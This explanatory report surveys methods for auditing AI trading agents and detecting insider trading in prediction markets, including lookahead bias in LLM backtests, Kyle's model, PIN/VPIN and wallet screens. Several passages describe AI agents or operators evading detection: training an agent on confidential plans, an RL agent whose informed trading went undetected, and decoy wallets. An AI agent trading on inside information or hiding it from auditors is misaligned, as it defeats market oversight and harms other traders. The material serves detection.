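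Live trades don't have this problem because nobody has written about the outcome yet, but the auditor's copies of A can. If the auditor uses a newer version of A's model, its training data may include the results of the contracts that A traded. The copies will then do too well, and an agent with a real tip will look no better than they do. An operator might also offer an impressive backtest with the same flaw as proof that its agent is skilled.

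The usual check compares performance before and after the training cutoff, the date at which the model's training data ends. Li and colleagues did this for their five systems on GPT-4o, whose cutoff was October 2023. They chose two half-year periods in which the market rose by nearly the same amount, 13.8% in 2021 and 13.4% in 2024. The systems' returns were 50% to 72% lower in the later period. They still kept 28% to 50% of their earlier returns, although the paper describes the fall as a collapse to "a statistical zero". Memory of the training data may not account for the whole fall, because two periods can also differ in ways that the overall market return doesn't capture.

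*Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2025) tests memory more directly. The model Llama-3.3-70B is given a company's name and a date, with no news, and must answer whether the share price went "up" or "down" that day, or "unknown". The combined probability of "up" and "down" measures how strongly the model seems to have memorised the day. For 29 July 2020, when Kodak's shares soared after news of a government loan, the model gave "up" a probability of about 99.99%.

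The researchers then had the model classify 91,357 headlines from 2012 to 2023 as good, neutral or bad for the company's shares. Each step up in its rating was associated with a next-day return 0.14 percentage points higher on days the model didn't recall, and 0.30 points higher on days it seemed certain about. Heavily reported days are easier to recall, and headlines may matter more on those days, so this difference alone doesn't prove that the model used its memory. But the model's answers to the date-only question also predicted returns, even though that question included no headline.

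The model's apparent memory disappeared after its cutoff in December 2023. In 7,806 questions about 2024, the combined probability it gave to "up" and "down" never reached 0.01%. Its judgements of headlines still predicted returns, with each one-step increase corresponding to a return 0.44 points higher. Some of its forecasting ability was therefore real, and comparing results from before and after the cutoff can help separate that ability from recall.

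An auditor can apply the same method to the copies before using them, by asking each one how A's contracts turned out, without giving it any other information, and dropping the contracts whose outcomes it seems to have memorized. The safest choice is the exact model version that A used, because its training ended before A's trades. That version may not stay available for long, since Gao and colleagues note that providers change and retire their models.

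Other remedies are weaker. *Agentic Trading* (2026), a survey of the field, describes tests that hide asset names and dates, but Gao and colleagues warn that a model may still recognise the events from other clues. *DatedGPT* (2026) trains a separate model from scratch for each cutoff year. This keeps later outcomes out of the training data, but each model is trained on only about 100 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), so it would probably understate what a leading commercial model could do with public data. Li, Wang and Ma (2026), in *Summoning the Oracle to Slay It*, reduce the influence of remembered outcomes while the model is answering. This helps somewhat. Across 11 models, the correlation between rankings before and after the cutoff rose from 0.78 to 0.85.

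Training can also give an agent private information that a comparison with exact copies would not reveal. Li, Zeng and colleagues trained two small models further on financial news from 2020 to 2022, then tested them on the first half of 2022. One model's accuracy rose from 52% to 72%, which would be worth about 0.15 bits per bet at even odds, while its accuracy on new data fell by about a fifth. An operator could train an agent the same way on a company's confidential plans before they become public. Every exact copy would then have the same information, so A would finish in the middle of the group. If A runs on a customised model, the auditor should make the copies from the original model and ask the operator what was in the additional training data.

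## Measuring informed trading from prices and order flow

An exchange that wants to rerun agent A on public data needs A's model, instructions and tools, which the operator may refuse to hand over. Economists have developed measures of informed trading that need only prices and orders. These measures rely on informed traders' tendency to push the price towards the value they know and to trade mostly on the same side of the market. Most of the measures describe a whole market, so they can help an auditor choose which markets to examine but are less useful for deciding which traders to suspect.

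### Price impact in Kyle's model

In Glosten and Milgrom's model each trader trades a single unit. Kyle (1985), in *Continuous Auctions and Insider Trading*, modelled an insider who chooses how much to trade. In the one-period version, an asset has an expected value of p₀, and its true value v varies around p₀ with variance S. The insider learns v and orders x shares. Noise traders order a random number of shares, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of u. Market makers see only the sum of these orders, the order flow, and set the price equal to the asset's expected value given that sum. In equilibrium the price is

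price = p₀ + λ × order flow.

The slope λ (lambda) is the price impact, or how far the price moves for each share of net buying.

An insider who orders x shares expects to pay p₀ + λx for each, and so expects a profit of (v − p₀ − λx)x. This is largest when x = (v − p₀)/2λ. A larger order would raise the price of every share by too much. At the best size, the insider's own order moves the price halfway from p₀ to v. The market makers know that an insider would trade this way, and they choose λ so that the price is right on average for each order flow. Only one positive value of λ fits both the insider's choice and theirs:

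λ = √S / 2u.

The insider's expected profit is then u√S / 2.

Suppose that √S is 2 dollars, so the true value is typically about 2 dollars away from what the public expects.

| Noise trading (u) | Price impact (λ) | Insider's expected profit |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 shares | 0.1 cents per share | $1,000 |
| 4,000 shares | 0.025 cents per share | $4,000 |

The insiders in the two markets know the same amount. Heavier noise trading in the second market hides larger orders, so its insider earns four times the profit, and the price impact is a quarter as large. An auditor comparing profits would conclude that the second insider knew more, and one comparing price impacts would conclude the opposite.

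Multiplying λ by the expected profit gives S/4, because the noise trading cancels out. The product is 1 in both rows, so √S is 2 dollars. In this model, an auditor who knows an agent's average profit and the market's price impact can therefore work out how much the agent knew.

The size of the insider's orders would not help, because their standard deviation is u, the same as for the noise traders' orders, whatever the value of S. If the insider's information became ten times as valuable, market makers would make the price ten times as sensitive to orders, and the insider would order the same number of shares.

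Kyle also extends the model to many rounds of trading. The insider then spreads orders over time, and the price gradually comes to reflect all of the insider's information by the end. An auditor should therefore expect a patient insider to make many modest trades instead of one large one.

These results assume an insider who trades optimally, and AI agents don't always do so. Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, put language models into Kyle's market as informed traders and varied the amount of noise trading. They scored how aggressively the agents traded on a scale where 0 is the competitive equilibrium, 1 is the restrained trading that would maximise the group's joint profit, and negative scores mean trading more than the equilibrium amount. GPT-5.5 traded almost exactly at the equilibrium, scoring 0.04 in a thin market and 0.01 in a deep one. Qwen3-8B, a small open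 model, scored −5.10 in the thin market and 1.37 in the deep one because it adjusted little to the amount of noise trading.

An agent like Qwen3-8B would mislead an auditor who used Kyle's formulas. Suppose the agent always orders 500 shares per dollar of mispricing, which is the best choice when u is 1,000. In the market where u is 4,000, with λ at its equilibrium value, it would earn $1,750 on average instead of $4,000. The auditor would then calculate √S as about $1.32, when it is really $2. As with Kelly's gambler, an estimate based on profit is too low when the agent uses its information badly.

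*Insider and stealth trading with dynamic legal risk* (2026) adds the threat of prosecution to Kyle's model and finds that severe penalties rule out arbitrarily large trades. It also describes how insiders concentrate on medium-sized trades to blend in with others. An agent that fears punishment for using privileged information may therefore trade less, and leave a fainter trace, than one that lawfully holds equally valuable information.

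### PIN and VPIN

Easley, Kiefer, O'Hara and Paperman introduced PIN, the probability of informed trading, in 1996. It uses only the number of buys and sells on each day. In their model, private news arrives on a share α of days. On those days, informed traders submit μ orders on average, all of them buys if the news is good and all sells if it is bad. Every day, uninformed traders submit an average of ε_b buys and ε_s sells. The share of all orders that come from informed traders is

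PIN = αμ / (αμ + ε_b + ε_s).

If news arrives on one day in five and brings 100 informed orders, informed traders submit an average of 20 orders a day. If uninformed traders submit 40 buys and 40 sells a day, the probability of informed trading (PIN) is 20 / (20 + 40 + 40), or 20%.

The auditor cannot observe α or μ directly. *How Much Screening Buys a Second?* (Adadurov, Airapetian and colleagues, 2026) explains that researchers estimate PIN by maximum likelihood, which means finding the parameter values that make the observed daily counts of buys and sells most probable. In the example, most days would have roughly 40 buys and 40 sells, and one day in five would have about 140 orders on one side and 40 on the other. The estimate attributes the extra orders on those lopsided days to informed traders.

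Lopsided days can have other causes. Suppose nobody has private news, but 100 AI agents run on the same model and all buy or all sell when a public forecast changes, which happens one day in five. The daily counts would be the same as before, and PIN would again be 20%.

Back, Crotty and Li (2018), in *Identifying Information Asymmetry in Securities Markets*, combined PIN with Kyle's model, so that private news arrives only sometimes and the insider chooses how to trade on it. They found that when the insider trades optimally, order flow alone cannot identify how much private information there is, so a researcher also needs price changes. The intuition comes from the one-period model, where more valuable information raises the price impact but leaves the order flow unchanged.

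VPIN, the volume-synchronised probability of informed trading, is a faster relative of PIN that Easley, López de Prado and O'Hara proposed in 2012. It divides trading into buckets of equal volume and averages how one-sided they are:

VPIN = average of |buys − sells| / bucket volume.

For example, suppose there are three buckets of $500. One has $400 of buys and $100 of sells, another has $250 of each, and the last has $50 of buys and $450 of sells. Imbalance is measured the same way whichever side is heavier, so the imbalances are 60%, 0% and 80%, and VPIN, their average, is about 47%.

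VPIN measures the imbalance between buying and selling, not the probability that a trade is informed, despite its name. Random trading also produces some imbalance. If a bucket holds 50 equal trades and each is equally likely to be a buy or a sell, its imbalance averages 11%. With five trades per bucket, the average is 37.5%. A trader who splits one large order into many pieces also makes the flow look one-sided, as Adadurov and colleagues point out, whether or not that trader has private information.

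VPIN became well known because its inventors reported that it was high in the hours before the Flash Crash of May 2010, when US share prices plunged and then recovered within minutes. Andersen and Bondarenko (2014), in *VPIN and the Flash Crash*, argued that its forecasting power came largely from its mechanical link with the intensity of trading. Bartlett and O'Hara summarise three of their objections:

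- VPIN changes with the method used to guess which trades were buys.
- The original studies compared each reading with the distribution over the full sample, including data from later dates that nobody could have had at the time.
- VPIN may forecast trouble because it tracks volatility and not because it tracks information.

VPIN's inventors disputed this in a rejoinder the same year. Later work by Easley, López de Prado, O'Hara and Zhang found almost no correlation between VPIN and the VIX, an index of how volatile traders expect the US stock market to be over the next month. This only partly answers the objection, which also concerns volatility within the day. O'Hara, who helped invent both PIN and VPIN, also co-authored the Kalshi study discussed below, which defends VPIN.

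The objection about guessing trade direction matters a great deal in prediction markets. Polymarket's blockchain records show who accepted a standing offer and on which side. *Polymarket-v1 Database* (Qin and Yang, 2026) used these records, which cover 1.2 billion trades, to check two standard methods of guessing. The tick rule counts a trade as a buy if the price has just risen, as a sell if it has just fallen, and the same as the previous trade if it hasn't changed. It was right 49.83% of the time. Bulk volume classification, which divides each batch of trading into buys and sells according to the price change, was right 50.51% of the time. Both methods guessed too many buys at low prices and too few at high prices. VPIN based on these guesses differed substantially from VPIN based on the true directions.

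Even with accurate trade directions, the measures were hard to interpret. In Qin and Yang's data, markets with a higher true VPIN had less accurate prices. If one-sided trading were mostly informed, we would expect it to make prices more accurate. Qin and Yang's estimates of Kyle's λ over time were also mostly negative, meaning that net buying went with falling prices. They suggest that this comes from prices converging on 0 or 1 as a contract nears settlement.

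### Price impact on Kalshi

Bartlett and O'Hara tested the measures on 41.6 million Kalshi trades, for which the exchange records the true direction. They compared 15,516 single-name markets, each about one person or company, with 462,651 broad-based markets on topics like stock indices, inflation and cryptocurrency prices. Inside knowledge is more common in single-name markets, so measures that detect it should be higher there.

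To estimate price impact (λ), the researchers divided each market's record into five-minute intervals and measured how strongly price changes went with net buying. They expressed prices as log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), because a one-cent move means much more at 5 cents than at 50. Price impact in broad-based markets was roughly half that in single-name markets, a significant difference (t = 10.88). Almost none of the price movement reversed afterwards, as one would expect if the orders carried information.

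Part of the gap may come from thin trading, because λ in Kyle's model also rises when noise trading falls. The comparison adjusts for volume, but among markets with at least 500 active intervals, the gap was only about a third as large as in the main sample. It was still significant (t = 6.01), so thin trading is unlikely to explain all of it.

Since every contract settles at 0 or 1 dollar, the researchers could also check whether the orders that moved prices backed the winning side. They estimated λ separately for intervals when net buying favoured the eventual winner and intervals when it favoured the loser. In single-name markets, the average λ was 0.000567 for the winning side and 0.000038 for the losing side. At those rates, 1,000 net contracts would move a 50-cent price to about 64 cents if the buyers were right and about 51 cents if they were wrong.

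Weather markets show why this check is necessary. Nobody can know tomorrow's highest temperature in Chicago, yet weather markets had a higher overall λ than single-name markets. Bartlett and O'Hara attribute this to shared forecasts. When a forecast changes, many traders buy the same side at once, which moves the price sharply in a thin market. These traders are often wrong. Weather contracts settled YES 39.7% of the time after strongly one-sided buying of YES, and 65.8% of the time after strongly one-sided buying of NO. An auditor who looked only at λ or VPIN would have mistaken these traders for insiders. AI agents that share a model could easily produce the same false positive.

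Traders without a private source can also place orders that move the price in the right direction. In January 2026 Kalshi had a market on whether anyone would say "Warner Bros" on Netflix's earnings call. When one of the company's chief executives said "Warner Brothers", YES rose to about 90 cents. Kalshi's rules required the exact phrase, and traders who noticed this bought NO. Over the next 40 minutes they traded 210,000 contracts, and YES fell below 40 cents. Traders who had posted standing offers lost $85,407 during the call. The buyers of NO were informed in the sense that matters for λ, but anyone could have listened to the call and read the rules.

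### VPIN on Kalshi

The usual way of choosing the bucket size failed on Kalshi because it gave buckets with a median of seven contracts. A single trade would often fill one, so VPIN was close to its maximum everywhere. Bartlett and O'Hara used buckets of $500 instead. They kept only buckets with an average price between 30 and 70 cents, because nearly everyone trades towards an outcome once it becomes clear. Then they averaged the imbalance over the previous 20 buckets and checked whether this average predicted the profit of makers (traders with standing offers) in the next bucket.

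| VPIN over the previous 20 buckets | Single-name: makers' average profit | Single-name: buckets with a loss | Broad-based: makers' average profit | Broad-based: buckets with a loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | $41 | 43.1% | $4 | 49.5% |
| Second-highest fifth | $46 | 44.8% | $11 | 49.3% |
| Highest fifth | −$12 | 51.7% | $10 | 49.7% |

In single-name markets, makers did well until VPIN was very high and then lost money, while in broad-based markets VPIN predicted nothing. The difference arises because the direction of trading predicted the outcome only in single-name markets. In the fifth of single-name buckets with the highest VPIN, contracts settled YES 35.9% of the time when recent flow favoured YES and 22.0% when it favoured NO. In broad-based markets the two figures were 50.0% and 50.2%. One-sided trading in a Bitcoin contract mostly follows the recent path of Bitcoin's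 price, which can still reverse before the contract settles.

The single-name result also held when the researchers adjusted for volatility within each bucket, which largely meets Andersen and Bondarenko's third objection for this market. But makers still avoided a loss in 48.3% of the buckets with the highest VPIN, so a high reading is a weak guide to the next $500 of trading and even weaker evidence that any particular trader was informed.

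### Profits from other traders' bias

An auditor might expect the most profitable traders on Kalshi to be informed traders who profit at the expense of market makers. The spread does little to protect the makers. They usually hold a contract until it settles, so they lose 50 cents when they sell YES at 50 cents to someone who knows the answer is YES. Customers pay on average about 3 cents more than the midpoint of the quotes, which would cover the makers' losses only if at most 6% of customers were informed.

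Makers nonetheless earn more than twice as much per contract in single-name markets as in broad-based ones, because their other customers overpay for YES. In single-name markets, contracts priced in the forties settled YES only 37% of the time. On average, single-name markets traded 4.5 percentage points above the rate at which they settled YES, compared with 0.2 points for broad-based markets. In single-name markets that settled NO, customers who had bought YES lost $18.2 million to the makers, and customers who had bought NO won $12.0 million from them. Even in the Bezos market, where some buyers of NO had a tip, the makers finished $29,274 ahead.

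This bias is large enough to account for a record like agent A's. Bartlett and O'Hara cite a Wall Street Journal analysis of more than 35,000 Kalshi markets on what people would say in public. In those markets, YES contracts priced at 50% settled YES only about 40% of the time, so an agent that always bought NO at 50 cents would have won about 60% of its contracts. Agent A won 55%. If it traded mainly in such markets and mainly bought NO, it did worse than it would have by always buying NO, which requires no information.

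The auditor should therefore compare A only with others who bought the same side at similar prices in the same kind of market. Mixing YES and NO buyers would average out the bias that A may have exploited.

Risk may explain why competition doesn't remove this easy profit. Bartlett and O'Hara calculate that makers who only sold YES in single-name markets would have earned $9.9 million, more than twice what makers earned from trading both sides. But their results would have varied more than three times as much from one market to the next, and every market in the worst fifth settled YES. In those markets, they would have sold to informed buyers without holding any cheap YES contracts to offset the loss. This pattern can help an auditor, because an agent that profits from other traders' optimism should do badly whenever the unlikely event happens, while an agent with inside knowledge should often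 profit from it.

Market makers may also gain from informed trading. In the simulations in *Market Informedness and Market-Maker Profitability* (2026), market makers that learned by trial and error tended to earn more as the market as a whole became better informed. They lost money on informed orders, but those orders also moved prices closer to the true value, and in a sufficiently informed market the gain from more accurate prices exceeded the losses.

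### From markets to individual traders

An auditor investigating an agent needs to measure the price impact of that agent's own trades. Bossaerts, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Price formation in field prediction markets*, developed a way to do this from Kyle's model. Their method looks for traders whose impact added information to the price, whereas ordinary price impact shows only that the price moved. In a large prediction-market dataset, these traders earned more on average than the theoretical minimum for an informed trader, and the other traders did not. An earlier version, *Price Formation in Field Prediction Markets* (2022), reports that the other traders, taken together, moved prices as noise traders would. Both versions report replications on other datasets.

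The profits are only partly independent confirmation. A trader who buys just before the price moves towards the right answer will usually make money, so a method that selects traders for this timing will tend to find profitable ones. The comparison with a theoretical minimum is a stricter test than checking for profit, but it cannot distinguish a trader with a tip from one who reads public information well.

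An auditor could apply the general idea to agent A by checking whether its trades made prices more accurate. Suppose each of A's purchases moves the price of the side it buys from 50 to 52 cents. If that side wins, the squared error of the price falls from 0.25 to about 0.23, and if it loses, the error rises to about 0.27. The price therefore becomes more accurate on average if A wins more than 51% of the time. A actually won 55% of the time, so its trades made prices more accurate on average. A noise trader who moved prices just as far but won half the time would have made them less accurate. Luck affects this result as it does A's profit, so the auditor still needs a long record and the corrections for related bets.

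Currency brokers face a similar task, because they know which client is behind each order. Cartea, Duran-Martin and Sánchez-Betancourt (2023), in *Detecting Toxic Flow*, studied 462,023 trades in euros and dollars by six clients of one broker. They called a trade toxic if the client could have closed it at a profit within a set time. They found that 6.6% of trades were toxic within one second, 38.2% within ten seconds and 71.0% within 70 seconds.

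Most of that increase does not require private information. A price that wanders at random will eventually move far enough in the client's favour to cover the spread, so nearly every trade becomes toxic if the broker waits long enough. Cartea and colleagues warn that a trade can be toxic or informed without being both. The price a fixed time after each trade is a safer guide to whether a trader knows something than the best price the trader could have got.

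They trained a neural network to predict which trades would turn toxic, using the state of the market and each client's position and past trades. Its predictions became substantially worse without the client information. An exchange that can link orders to accounts should therefore be able to detect much more than an outsider who sees only anonymous prices and volumes.

### Tests with known insiders

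Measures of informed trading are hard to validate because in most markets nobody knows for certain who was informed. A few studies have tested these measures on traders who were known to be informed.

*Do Prices Reveal the Presence of Informed Trading?* (Collin-Dufresne and Fos, 2015) uses American disclosure rules to identify informed trades. An activist investor who acquires more than 5% of a company's shares must file a Schedule 13D, which lists the investor's trades over the previous 60 days. While buying, the activist knows that a campaign for change is coming, and the share price usually rises when the public finds out. The paper uses 3,126 filings from 1994 to 2010 to compare the days on which activists bought with other days.

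Prices rose on the days when activists were buying, but the standard measures of adverse selection, which should have been higher than usual, were lower. The researchers attribute this to activists buying when the market was unusually liquid and often posting standing offers instead of accepting other people's. The choice of day can make price impact a misleading measure of informed trading. In Kyle's formula, if an insider waits for a day when noise trading is 4,000 shares instead of 1,000, price impact falls to a quarter of its usual level while the insider is trading.

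Activists trade lawfully and can take weeks to do so. Ahern (2020), in *Do Proxies for Informed Trading Measure Informed Trading?*, tested the standard measures on illegal insider trades, using details collected by hand from US enforcement cases. Few of the measures reliably detected these trades. Absolute order imbalance, the quantity that VPIN averages, was more reliable than spreads or Kyle's λ. The cases include only insiders who were caught. They may have been less careful than the rest, so the measures could well do worse against insiders in general.

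In a simulation, the researcher decides who is informed. *Reinforcement Learning in Simulated Financial Markets* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2025), a student project at MIT, trained an informed agent by reinforcement learning, rewarding actions that led to profit. At each step the agent could buy or sell up to 200 shares or do nothing. No one told it to hide, but it learned to trade less than the maximum when the price was very far from the value it had been given. It also learned to time its orders based on its existing position and whether the price had just risen or fallen.

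The researchers then tested whether an observer could tell that such an agent was informed. In some runs the agent received a real signal about the asset's value, and in others it received a signal about an unrelated value. A neural network classified each run using only public quotes, including spreads, recent price changes and the amounts on offer. It was right about 50% of the time, no better than chance.

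The network in Liu and colleagues' experiment found no trace of private information in public quotes, but this does not establish their broader conclusion that no trace is detectable. The network also failed to detect when the researchers removed the agent's trading. They attribute this to adjustments by the market makers, but it could equally mean that the network was a poor detector. It also had much less data than an exchange would have. With account records and final values, an auditor could check which agents made money, since an agent trading on an unrelated signal would not be expected to profit from it.

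The usual measures can also miss an informed agent that acts as a market maker, because PIN, VPIN and λ all track the traders who accept standing offers, not those who post them. *Spreads Don't Price a Rival Market Maker's Information* (Oberle, Berriaud and Wattenhofer, 2026) simulated markets with two to four learning market makers, one of which received a private signal about where the price was heading. As the signal improved from useless to perfect, the informed maker earned a larger share of the profits, but the other makers' spreads stayed almost the same or narrowed.

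In a simpler version with one strategic maker, where the researchers could calculate the best strategy exactly, perfect information raised the maker's profit by 37%. The informed maker used its information to shift the balance between its two quotes. When the price was about to rise, it raised its bid to buy more and raised its ask to sell less. An auditor who watched for widening spreads would have missed this. An exchange that stores each agent's quotes can measure it directly by checking whether an agent regularly leans towards buying before prices rise and towards selling before they fall.

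## Screening individual accounts for insider trading

An exchange that can tie every order to an account can look for individual traders who seem to have had a tip. It scores their trades for signs of advance knowledge, checks how often luck would produce the same signs, and links accounts that may belong to one person. Because these scores can't show that a suspect had access to the information, the exchange then looks for evidence that they did.

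The auditor first has to decide whether to score an account's whole history or each event separately. The whole history is the natural choice for finding a trader who is always slightly ahead, but an insider may know about only one event. Scoring agent A on each event could reveal a few certain wins that don't show in its total of 330, but only if A bet differently on the contracts it had inside information about.

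Scoring each event separately also makes a win weak evidence. A trader who buys at a fair price of 7 cents will win by luck 7% of the time. With 20 agents each betting on 60 events, there are 1,200 agent-event pairs to test, so a Bonferroni correction would require a p-value of about 0.004%. A screen of single events therefore has to consider how the trader bet as well as whether the bet won.

### Five signs of a tip

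Mitts and Ofir, in *From Iran to Taylor Swift*, screened more than 93,000 Polymarket markets from February 2024 to February 2026. The data covered nearly 50,000 wallets, the blockchain addresses that serve as accounts there. For each pair of a wallet and a market, they combined five signals into one score:

- how large the bet was compared with other traders' bets
- how large it was compared with the same trader's usual bets
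- how much profit it made
- how shortly before the event the trader placed it
- how consistently the trader bought one side

Screening is meant to find trading records like that of an account called Magamyman. On 28 February 2026, the account began buying contracts on an American strike on Iran 71 minutes before the news broke, when the price implied a 17% chance of a strike. It made about $553,000.

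The screen flagged 210,718 wallet-market pairs. Of these, 69.9% made money, a rate Mitts and Ofir estimate to be more than 60 standard deviations above chance, and their combined profit was about $143 million. Mitts calls the method "just a statistical screen" in a Columbia Law School interview, *Professor Joshua Mitts on Prediction Markets and Informed Trading*. The researchers warn that a profitable bet may have been a hedge against a loss elsewhere, and that some patterns may be coincidences. The screen also misses some insiders, since it covers only purchases, ignores positions below $500 and cannot detect traders who deliberately keep their bets small.

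### What the win rate is worth

Harry Crane, a statistician at Rutgers University, objected to using profit in the score. He told Business Insider that a winning bet gets "disproportionately more weight than a losing bet of the exact same type" (*'Informed' traders on Polymarket netted $143 million in 'anomalous' profit since 2024*, 2026).

This kind of selection can produce a high win rate even among uninformed traders. Suppose such traders buy 1,000 contracts at a fair price of 50 cents, and 500 of them win. If the screen flags 23% of the winners and 10% of the losers, it picks out 115 winners and 50 losers, so the flagged bets have a win rate of about 70%.

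The prices that traders paid show that most of the high win rate on Polymarket came from buying favourites, which usually win. *Different Markets, Different Regulatory Priorities* (Macey and Enriques, 2026) reports figures from a revised version of the study. Among the 197,705 flagged pairs in settled markets, 75.03% held the winning side, and the purchase prices implied that 74.35% would. Selecting on profit probably inflated the win rate by no more than the remaining 0.69 percentage points, unless these traders would otherwise have done worse than their prices implied.

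Even that small excess is doubtful evidence of private information. A screen that was about 4% more likely to flag a winning bet than a losing one at the same price would produce all of it. The excess is 7 standard deviations if every pair is independent, but only 1.6 if the pairs come in groups of 20 that win or lose together.

The revised study finds a larger effect in dollars. Pairs in the two highest score bands earned $171.8 million more than their prices implied, while pairs in the other two earned $52.8 million less. Macey and Enriques see this as evidence of an informational advantage, though not of insider trading. But if the score rewards profit, ranking coin-toss bets by it would also show gains at the top and losses at the bottom.

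An auditor can avoid this problem by ranking bets on the other four signals before checking which ones won. The randomised baseline again uses the same trades but draws one random outcome per event, with the prices as probabilities. If the high-ranking bets beat this baseline, selection on profit cannot be the reason.

The ranking also put obvious suspects far down the list. Business Insider reports that most of the top 20 bets concerned the 2024 American election, for which some traders had built county-by-county forecasts. An account called ricosuave666 made about $155,000 on Israeli strikes on Iran in June 2025, and its gains closely matched those that Israeli authorities attribute to a person charged with using military secrets. Its most suspicious bet ranked 3,662nd.

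### Why methods flag different cases

Nechepurenko compares this screen with tests of whole accounts and with a score for whole markets. The Information Leakage Score measures how much of a market's total price movement happened before the public news:

leakage = (price just before the news − opening price) / (settlement value − opening price)

In the Bezos market, YES fell from about 70 cents to 30 before the game and settled at zero. If 70 cents was the opening price, the score is (30 − 70) / (0 − 70), or 57%. The score can detect a tip that spreads among many small traders, none of whom looks unusual alone, but it cannot identify who had the tip. A good public forecast could also move the price just as early.

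The score is hard to use on the markets where insiders are most likely. *Information Leakage at Population Scale* tried to compute it for 12,708 Polymarket markets on military, corporate and regulatory events. This worked for 88, and only 12 of those scores stayed stable when the assumed time of the news moved slightly. Of 32 markets with documented suspicions of insider trading, just one qualified. Many contracts depended on words such as "strike" or "custody", which made it hard to say exactly when the event happened.

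Contracts with deadlines also lose value while nothing happens. Suppose a contract on an attack this month opens at 30 cents and drifts down to 10. Insiders then push it up to 15 just before the attack. The leakage score is (15 − 30) / (100 − 30), or −21%, despite the insiders' buying. The paper adjusts for this drift, but the adjustment requires an estimate of how likely the event was at each point.

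The three methods respond differently to three kinds of informed trading:

| Method | One large bet on a tip | Small edge over hundreds of events | Tip shared by many small traders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market leakage score | Missed if the price barely moves | Usually missed | Often flagged |
| Wallet-event screen | Often flagged | Usually missed | Usually missed |
| Account skill test | Missed | Flagged if the record is long enough | Usually missed |

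Macey and Enriques note that the Maduro bets had no noticeable effect on the price. The skill test by Gómez-Cram and his co-authors classed the account that placed them as lucky because it had traded on only one event. They therefore added a separate screen for one-off insiders. In the April version, it flagged accounts that opened in the seven days before an event, traded only on that event and then stopped. The accounts also had to trade at least $1,000 and make at least $1,000 in profit.

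This screen flagged 1,950 accounts, including those in the Maduro case. The direction of their trades strongly predicted outcomes (t = 8.65), but the profit requirement almost guarantees this, since an account that makes money on one event has usually backed the winner. Nechepurenko points out that many honest traders would fit the profile too, including newcomers drawn in by a famous event, people who open accounts to collect promotions, and regular traders who use a new account for each event to protect their privacy.

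### Followers and decoys

Polymarket's trades are public, so anyone can search for apparent insiders and copy them. The Anti-Corruption Data Collective's *Insider Risks in Polymarket Political Markets* (2026) examined 66,425 longshot bets, which it defines as at least $2,500 spent within an hour at an average price of 35 cents or less. Fair prices would imply that at most 35% of these bets win. The win rate was 14% overall, 25% in political markets, and 52% in markets on military matters.

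The military figure suggests that some bettors had advance knowledge, but it doesn't measure how many. A single attack can settle dozens of contracts at once, so the winning bets are not independent. Copying also inflates the count. If 20 traders copy one insider, a screen may flag 21 winning bets based on one tip.

In its August 2026 report *Classifying Insider Trading Risk*, the Anti-Corruption Data Collective tried to separate insiders from followers. It sorted 12,355 wallets that had made longshot bets into four groups, including 3,278 high-volume "Whales", 760 partly automated "Bots" and 556 "Orcas", the most likely insiders. An Orca bets on only one or two types of market and wins at least 75% of its longshot bets. In the accompanying statement, *Prediction market traders mimic potential military insiders, threatening operational security*, the Collective counted 152 Orcas in military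 markets, with winnings of more than $8 million.

Orcas earned an average return of 132%, while Whales lost 2% and Bots lost 1%. This comparison is weak evidence of inside knowledge because Orcas are defined partly by their high win rate. A wallet with only one longshot bet has a 14% chance of a perfect record, so if each of the 12,355 wallets had bet once, about 1,700 would have perfect records by luck. Over half of the Orcas made their first longshot bet within two days of opening an account, which is more useful evidence because the definition doesn't require it.

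The Anti-Corruption Data Collective found that Orcas bet first around the strikes on Iran in June 2025 and February 2026, and that Whales and Bots then took the same side. The later traders may have copied the Orcas or reacted to the same public signs of an attack. Either way, their bets would look much like an insider's because they were large, well timed and on the winning side.

An AI agent built to copy suspected insiders' trades could resemble an Orca even more closely. It would trade rarely, bet heavily and win often, using only public data. To test agent A for this, the auditor should check whether its purchases regularly come just after those of certain other wallets. The public-data copies of A also need the live record of other traders' purchases. Without it, they would do worse than A, and the advantage A gets from following other wallets would look like private information.

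A trader can also imitate an insider to attract followers, and a real insider can lose money. In *Guessing Games*, Sethi describes an account that opened on 14 January 2026 and spent over $40,000 betting that the United States would strike Iran that day. It bought about 250,000 contracts at an average of 15.6 cents. No strike came, and the contracts expired worthless. Sethi thinks the trader may well have learned of a real plan but not of its postponement. A screen that requires a profit would discard this account, even though its owner may have had classified information.

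His other explanation is that the account was a decoy. The price rose as high as 55 cents while the account was buying, so the same person could have bet against a strike through a second wallet. If that wallet had sold 250,000 contracts at 40 cents, the two positions would have offset each other and left a profit of about $61,000 whether or not the strike happened. The profit would be in the second wallet, which would look like a sceptic's, while the wallet that looked like an insider's would show a loss.

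### When insiders are rare

Even an accurate screen mostly flags honest accounts if insiders are rare. Suppose 1 account in 1,000 belongs to an insider, and a screen flags 80% of insider accounts and 1% of honest ones. Among 100,000 accounts, it flags 80 of the 100 insider accounts and 999 of the 99,900 honest ones. Only 80 of the 1,079 flagged accounts, or about 7%, belong to insiders.

Catching every insider would raise the share of flagged accounts that belong to insiders to only 9%. Reducing false positives helps much more. If the screen caught the same proportion of insiders as before but flagged 0.1% of honest accounts instead of 1%, the share would rise to 44%.

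The auditor can also start with markets where insiders are more common. If 1 account in 50 in a military market had inside knowledge, 62% of the original screen's flags would be correct. In a market on the price of Bitcoin, where hardly anyone can know the outcome, nearly every flag would be false.

Nobody knows the true share of insiders on Polymarket. Macey and Enriques cite a June version of the paper by Gómez-Cram and his co-authors, which found 967 likely insiders among 1.72 million accounts, or about 1 in 1,800. At that rate, only 4% of the accounts flagged by the example screen would be insiders. But the count comes from a screen whose error rate is unknown, and it halved when the criteria changed between the April and June versions.

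A second kind of evidence can make a flag much more reliable. Suppose the auditor checks the 1,079 flagged accounts for a link to the people who decided the event, and that half of the insiders but only 1% of the honest traders have one. About 40 insiders and 10 honest traders remain, so 80% of the remaining accounts belong to insiders. However, the two checks together miss 60 of the original 100 insiders. The second check also has to be independent of the first. Checking again for large, well-timed bets would mostly select the same followers and lucky newcomers.

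### Linking traders to events and to each other

Stock-market regulators often start with an event, such as a takeover announcement that moves a share price. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which oversees American brokers, looks for people who traded shortly before the announcement. It can send the company a list of their names and ask whether anyone who knew about the deal recognises them. Takeovers are worth checking because insider trading occurs before one in five mergers and acquisitions, compared with one in twenty earnings announcements, according to an estimate cited by Macey and Enriques.

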